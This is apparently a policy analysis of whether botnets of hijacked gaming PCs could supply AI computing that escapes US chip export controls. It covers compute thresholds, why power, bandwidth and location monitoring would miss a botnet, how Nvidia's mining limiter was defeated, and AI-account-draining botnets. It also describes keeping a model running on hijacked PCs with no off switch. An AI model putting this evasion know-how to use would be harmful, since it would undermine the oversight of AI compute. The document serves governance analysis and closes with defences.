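Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send China any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and the US government normally refuses to grant one, according to Walton in *Maximum PC* (January 2024). The RTX 4090 was over the limit. Nvidia then made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, which is under it, according to James in *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)*. SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China* reports that the rules also keep the RTX 5090 out of China.

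| Card | TPP | Position in China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | about 2,000 | Below the US limit |
| RTX 5080 | about 3,600 | Below the US limit |
| RTX 5090 D v2 | about 4,750 | Meets the US rules, but Chinese customs refuses it |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,300 | Needs a US licence |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | Needs a US licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | Needs a US licence |

Nvidia designed the RTX 5090 D v2 for China, with 24 GB of memory instead of 32. In May 2026, Chinese customs told shippers and card makers that it would not approve imports of the card, according to Peddie's *Second best not good enough says China*. Chinese buyers can still get the RTX 5080, which Asia Times describes as outside the US controls.

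Below a TPP of 4,800, the rules depend on the market a card is made for. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* compares two cards that each have a TPP of 1,936. Nvidia can freely ship the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, to China, but not the L4, a data-centre card.

A January 2026 US rule eased the licence review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB per second, including faster chips such as Nvidia's H200, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). The RTX 5090 is below both limits, but exporters would still need a licence.

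In October 2026, the US retailer Micro Center began asking RTX 5090 buyers for photo ID, the place where they would install the card, and a signed promise to keep it in the US (Morales, 2026, *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*). The form follows federal guidance but doesn't appear to be a legal requirement (TweakTown, 2026, *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID*). If someone later hijacked the card, the buyer wouldn't be breaking the promise, because the card would still be in their home.

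The newest US rule covers remote use, but only through data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, counted across data centres that work as one. That is about 760 H100s or 1,800 RTX 5090s.

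None of these rules covers hijacked gaming PCs. At most a few per cent of gaming PCs have a card above the 4,800 limit, and a hijacker abroad can use even those without exporting anything. Hijacking a PC is a crime in most countries, but under computer misuse laws rather than laws about AI chips.

### Controls that researchers have proposed

Other proposals would do little better. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 ways to monitor AI hardware, verify claims about its use or enforce limits on it. Most depend on a cloud provider, a data centre or a special circuit in the chip. A botnet has no cloud provider to check its customers. Location tracking can detect smuggled chips but not hijacked cards, which stay in their owners' PCs.

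Power monitoring would also miss a botnet. Ansari cites an estimate that training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, took about 3,600 kWh a day, which is easy to see at one site. About 4,400 hijacked RTX 5070s, each running for 3.3 hours a day, would use as much electricity but add less than 1 kWh a day to each home's use.

Another proposal would limit the connection between chips to less than 1 GB per second outside an approved group. The median US home uploads at less than a hundredth of that speed, so the limit would not affect hijacked PCs.

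Circuits that count operations or switch a chip off could work on gaming cards if manufacturers built them in. Ansari cites an estimate that such circuits would take 18 months to four years to develop for AI chips and another four years to become common. Many gaming cards last longer than that, so hijackers could still use cards without them well into the 2030s.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict one kind of work on gaming cards. In February 2021, when miners were buying up cards that gamers wanted, it announced that the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The driver, the card's firmware and the chip checked one another to stop users from removing the limit.

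The limit failed within weeks, when Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that lifted it. In May 2021, Nvidia introduced an improved limit and added it to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards. By August, mining software could reach about 70% of full speed on these cards, and in May 2022 a mining company released software that restored full speed. Ethereum ended mining that September, and Nvidia soon dropped the limit.

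A similar limit on AI would be harder to design. Ethereum mining was a single calculation with a recognisable pattern, but AI programs vary widely, and games use the same circuits as AI to sharpen their images. Many owners also buy gaming cards partly to run AI, and Nvidia advertises them for it. Halving the speed wouldn't deter hijackers much, since they would still get the other half for free.

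A cruder restriction has lasted for several generations of gaming cards. It halves the speed of the 32-bit sums that AI training normally uses. The limit works without detecting AI work, so there is no detection to evade. But it only slows the cards, and the estimates of a botnet's computing power already allow for it.

### How much would be enough

The threshold in the November rule shows how much computing power the US government considers significant. A very successful botnet of 75,000 gaming cards would supply as much effective compute as about 120 H100s running at their peak. In practice, H100s reach only about 35% of their peak, so the botnet could replace about 340 of them, less than half of the 760 that the threshold represents. A botnet with Conficker's share of PCs could replace about 3,400, well over the threshold.

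A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a far higher threshold. It required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second and connected at over 100 gigabits per second. Even the Conficker-sized botnet's theoretical computing speed would be only about a quarter of that threshold, and its home connections would be more than a thousand times too slow.

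These comparisons apply only to work that the PCs can do separately. If the 75,000 cards had to train one small model together, they would do the work of about five H100s. Malware could therefore gather a significant amount of computing power, by the new rule's standard, only if it spread about as widely as Conficker and the PCs could do the work separately.

### Which controlled work a botnet could do

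The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to stop foreign rivals from training and running advanced models that could help them develop weapons, spy through computer networks or spread disinformation. A botnet can't train these models, because home internet connections and graphics card memory limit it to models so small that no government tries to control them.

Running small models in bulk is more realistic. The Crackonosh-sized botnet could produce at most about 7 million tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model. At a tenth of that rate, it could write 200 million messages of 300 tokens each per day, enough for a huge spam or disinformation campaign. But one RTX 5070 at a tenth of its maximum rate could write 43,000 such messages a day. Most spammers would have more trouble delivering messages than writing them, so they wouldn't need thousands of graphics cards.

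Anyone can already download a small model and run it on a legally bought PC, and chip controls don't prevent this. The advanced models the new rule addresses don't fit on a gaming card.

Generating training data is the best example of divisible work that counts under existing rules. The EU's AI Act counts the computing used to generate synthetic data toward a model's total. Over 30 days, the 75,000-card botnet could do 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3% of the EU's threshold of 10^25. A developer who hid that work from regulators would reduce the reported total only slightly.

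A botnet could also generate practice answers for a model that learns by trial and error, as scattered machines did for INTELLECT-2. The model has to fit on each PC's graphics card, so a botnet could help improve a model with 8 billion parameters but not one with hundreds of billions.

Password cracking isn't AI, but it suits hijacked gaming PCs better than any AI job does. Each card can test guesses on its own, with little memory and almost no communication. An RTX 4090 can test nearly 300 billion guesses per second against an old Windows password format, but fewer than 200,000 against bcrypt, which is designed to be slow to test. Websites can limit the damage by storing passwords in a slow format.

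### What an hour on a gaming card is worth

An RTX 5070 at full load uses about 4.5 cents of electricity an hour at the average US household price. Since Ethereum ended mining, most cards have earned less than their electricity costs, so an hour of mining usually brings in less than 4.5 cents. At the height of the 2021 mining boom, a good card could earn 10 to 20 cents an hour.

Renting is cheap too. Salad's public prices in 2025 ranged from a few cents an hour for older cards to roughly 15 to 30 cents for an RTX 4090. PC Gamer's *An AI company has been generating porn with gamers' idle GPU time* reports that the network pays owners in vouchers for games such as *Fortnite* and *Roblox*. One customer, the image-sharing site CivitAI, varies the work it sends with demand. According to the article, Salad probably can't see the images its users' cards produce. A customer might therefore be able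 to hide what it is doing from a lawful network as well, although the company would have a record of the payment.

At 14% availability, a PC infected for the average of 36 days provides about 121 hours of GPU time:

121 hours × 5 cents = $6

That is what the time would cost on a lawful network. A criminal would probably have to charge less, because hijacked PCs disappear without warning and customers would have no one to complain to. Mining with Crackonosh earned about $9 per infected device, and the thieves behind the Steam malware took about $27 per infected PC. A criminal could steal the passwords first and rent out the graphics card afterwards, but the card's noise and heat might lead the owner to find the malware while the stolen accounts were still useful.

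Someone who wants the computing power for themselves has little reason to hijack PCs either. The 75,000-card botnet would have about 7,900 usable cards at any moment. Renting that many at 5 cents an hour each would cost about $400 an hour, and Salad alone has about 60,000 GPUs active each day. A botnet would save that money, but keeping it at 75,000 cards would take about 2,100 new infections a day.

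### Botnets that sell AI work or steal AI accounts

In July 2026, the security company Flare described an underground advertisement for Mycelium, a botnet that would rent out infected computers for AI work. The seller said the botnet would check each machine's processor, graphics card, AI models and stolen accounts, then assign it suitable jobs. It was the first botnet Flare had seen offered as an AI service (Morag, 2026, *Mycelium Framework*).

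There is no evidence that Mycelium works. The seller provided no code or demonstration, and Flare found no other trace of it when it searched underground sources. Morag thinks parts of the advertisement are wildly exaggerated but considers most of the features credible, because other malware already has them. Those features make the product possible, but they don't show that anyone has built it or could sell the computing power.

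Mycelium wouldn't focus on gaming PCs. Its advertised ways of breaking in mostly target company servers. The seller also plans to reserve the most valuable jobs for machines with stolen access to commercial models such as GPT-4 or Claude, and to leave bulk spam and simple phishing drafts to models running on victims' own hardware.

Other botnets advertised or discovered in 2026 target accounts directly. In July, researchers at QiAnXin XLab, a Chinese security laboratory, found one called NadMesh. It searches for poorly protected AI servers and steals the keys to their owners' cloud accounts, according to *NadMesh Botnet Marks the Shift From AI Compute Theft to Credential Harvesting* (Callahan, 2026). The operator's control panel listed 3,811 stolen Amazon cloud keys but only 12 or 16 active machines. Neither figure is reliable, because the panel's numbers contradict one another. But a thief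 needs far fewer machines to collect keys than to collect computing power.

AI servers are also better targets for someone who does want GPU time. Callahan mentions that in April 2026 criminals hijacked servers running the image generator ComfyUI and used them to mine cryptocurrency. A server with eight H100s that ran all day at 35% of its peak would supply as much effective compute as about 1,800 infected gaming PCs, and it has enough memory for much larger models.

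The x47.c botnet, which its seller advertised in August for $200 to $950, drains victims' AI accounts without giving the attacker any useful computing. Given a valid key to an account, it sends paid requests until the credit runs out, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods*. The seller suggests using this against competitors. The malware also steals login tokens for AI websites, but the seller's documentation doesn't show it turning them into keys.

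Attackers used $600,000 of AI credit with a key stolen from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, according to an Infosecurity Magazine headline that Mascellino's article links to. At 5 cents per card per hour, that money would rent, for about two months, as many cards as the 75,000-card botnet has working at any one time. A stolen key also gives access to models that no gaming card can run, but the provider can cancel the key at any time, so the access may not last long.

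### Easier routes for a large developer

A company or government that wanted to train a large model despite US controls would need thousands of chips close together, which smuggling provides. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the 670 watts per H100-equivalent implied by Epoch AI's figures, that would be about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, thousands of times as many as a very successful botnet could replace.

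Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China, because many servers pass through other countries. Not all of these servers contain AI chips, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which Nanos and colleagues say is too much for ordinary servers. The conversion to H100s is rough, but even if SemiAnalysis's estimate were ten times too high, the comparison with a botnet would hardly change.

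These routes are becoming harder to use. In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring its cloud partners abroad to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese, while the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips rose to $2.8 million, according to Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Higher prices make every alternative more attractive, but hijacked PCs are still limited by their memory and connection speeds.

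Buying gaming cards is more practical than hijacking them. AI companies have reportedly been rebuilding RTX 5090 D v2 cards with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount (Wccftech, *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA’s RTX 5090 D v2*). A company that owns the cards can put them in one building, connect them with fast cables and run them all day. If consumer cards are a gap in export controls, it is mainly because companies can buy them and use them this way.

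### Whether scattered computing weakens the controls

Some researchers expect AI training to spread beyond the data centres that governments can see. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network without a central coordinator would leave authorities with nobody to hold responsible and no obvious way to stop a dangerous model. They argue that even a model anyone can download currently needs specialised computers to run at scale, and authorities can intervene where those computers are.

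Ansari thinks large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. He also describes Mueller's more sceptical view that AI computing is ordinary distributed computing. On that view, governments could control it only by controlling all distributed computing, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best.

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful for the foreseeable future, for three reasons. New training methods change where developers can put their chips but don't reduce the number they need. Large developers can adopt any method that works for small ones and use it on far more hardware. Poorer groups also can't easily match the fast memory in advanced chips, which can account for nearly half the chips' cost.

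The two positions are compatible, and Kryś and colleagues hold parts of both. Training over the internet may well let a group with a few hundred good chips in several countries avoid attention. Covenant-72B, for example, used data-centre chips in different places. That is a reason to watch small and medium-sized clusters, but it has little bearing on home PCs, which have too little memory and lose their connections too often.

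Botnets are more relevant to the concern about shutting models down. An operator could keep a small model running on thousands of PCs without a cloud account that anyone could close. The strongest models are much harder to hide this way, because each copy would need dozens of PCs, and those PCs keep dropping out.

Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it enables beyond what people can already do. By that test, a botnet of gaming PCs adds very little risk, because people can already run small models on their own computers, rent gaming cards for a few cents an hour, or steal access to much better models.

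### Defences that already apply

The measures that limit AI work on hijacked PCs are the same ones that limit every other use of a botnet. Antivirus software, Windows security updates and warnings from internet providers reduce the number of infected machines. None of these measures is among Ansari's 20 mechanisms.

Shortening infections is as effective at shrinking a botnet as preventing them. If the number of new infections each day stayed the same, cutting their average length from 36 days to 18 would halve the botnet's size. A minority of long infections account for most of the infected time, so internet providers and security companies could achieve much of that reduction by focusing on owners who don't respond to a first warning.

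Morag advises companies to learn the normal GPU use of computers that shouldn't be running AI, so that unexpected work stands out. Few households would do this, but antivirus software could do it for them. The software would have to allow for games and for AI programs that the owner runs on purpose.

The researchers who found x47.c recommend dealing with stolen AI accounts by cancelling exposed keys, comparing bills with actual use, and limiting spending and automatic top-ups. These steps protect access to models far more capable than those a gaming PC can run.

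Takedowns can also shut down a decentralised network that might otherwise have no off switch. In the 2023 operation against Qakbot, the FBI redirected infected PCs to its own servers and sent them a program that removed the malware. Authorities can't always do this, and a botnet is harder to seize if its machines pass instructions among themselves.
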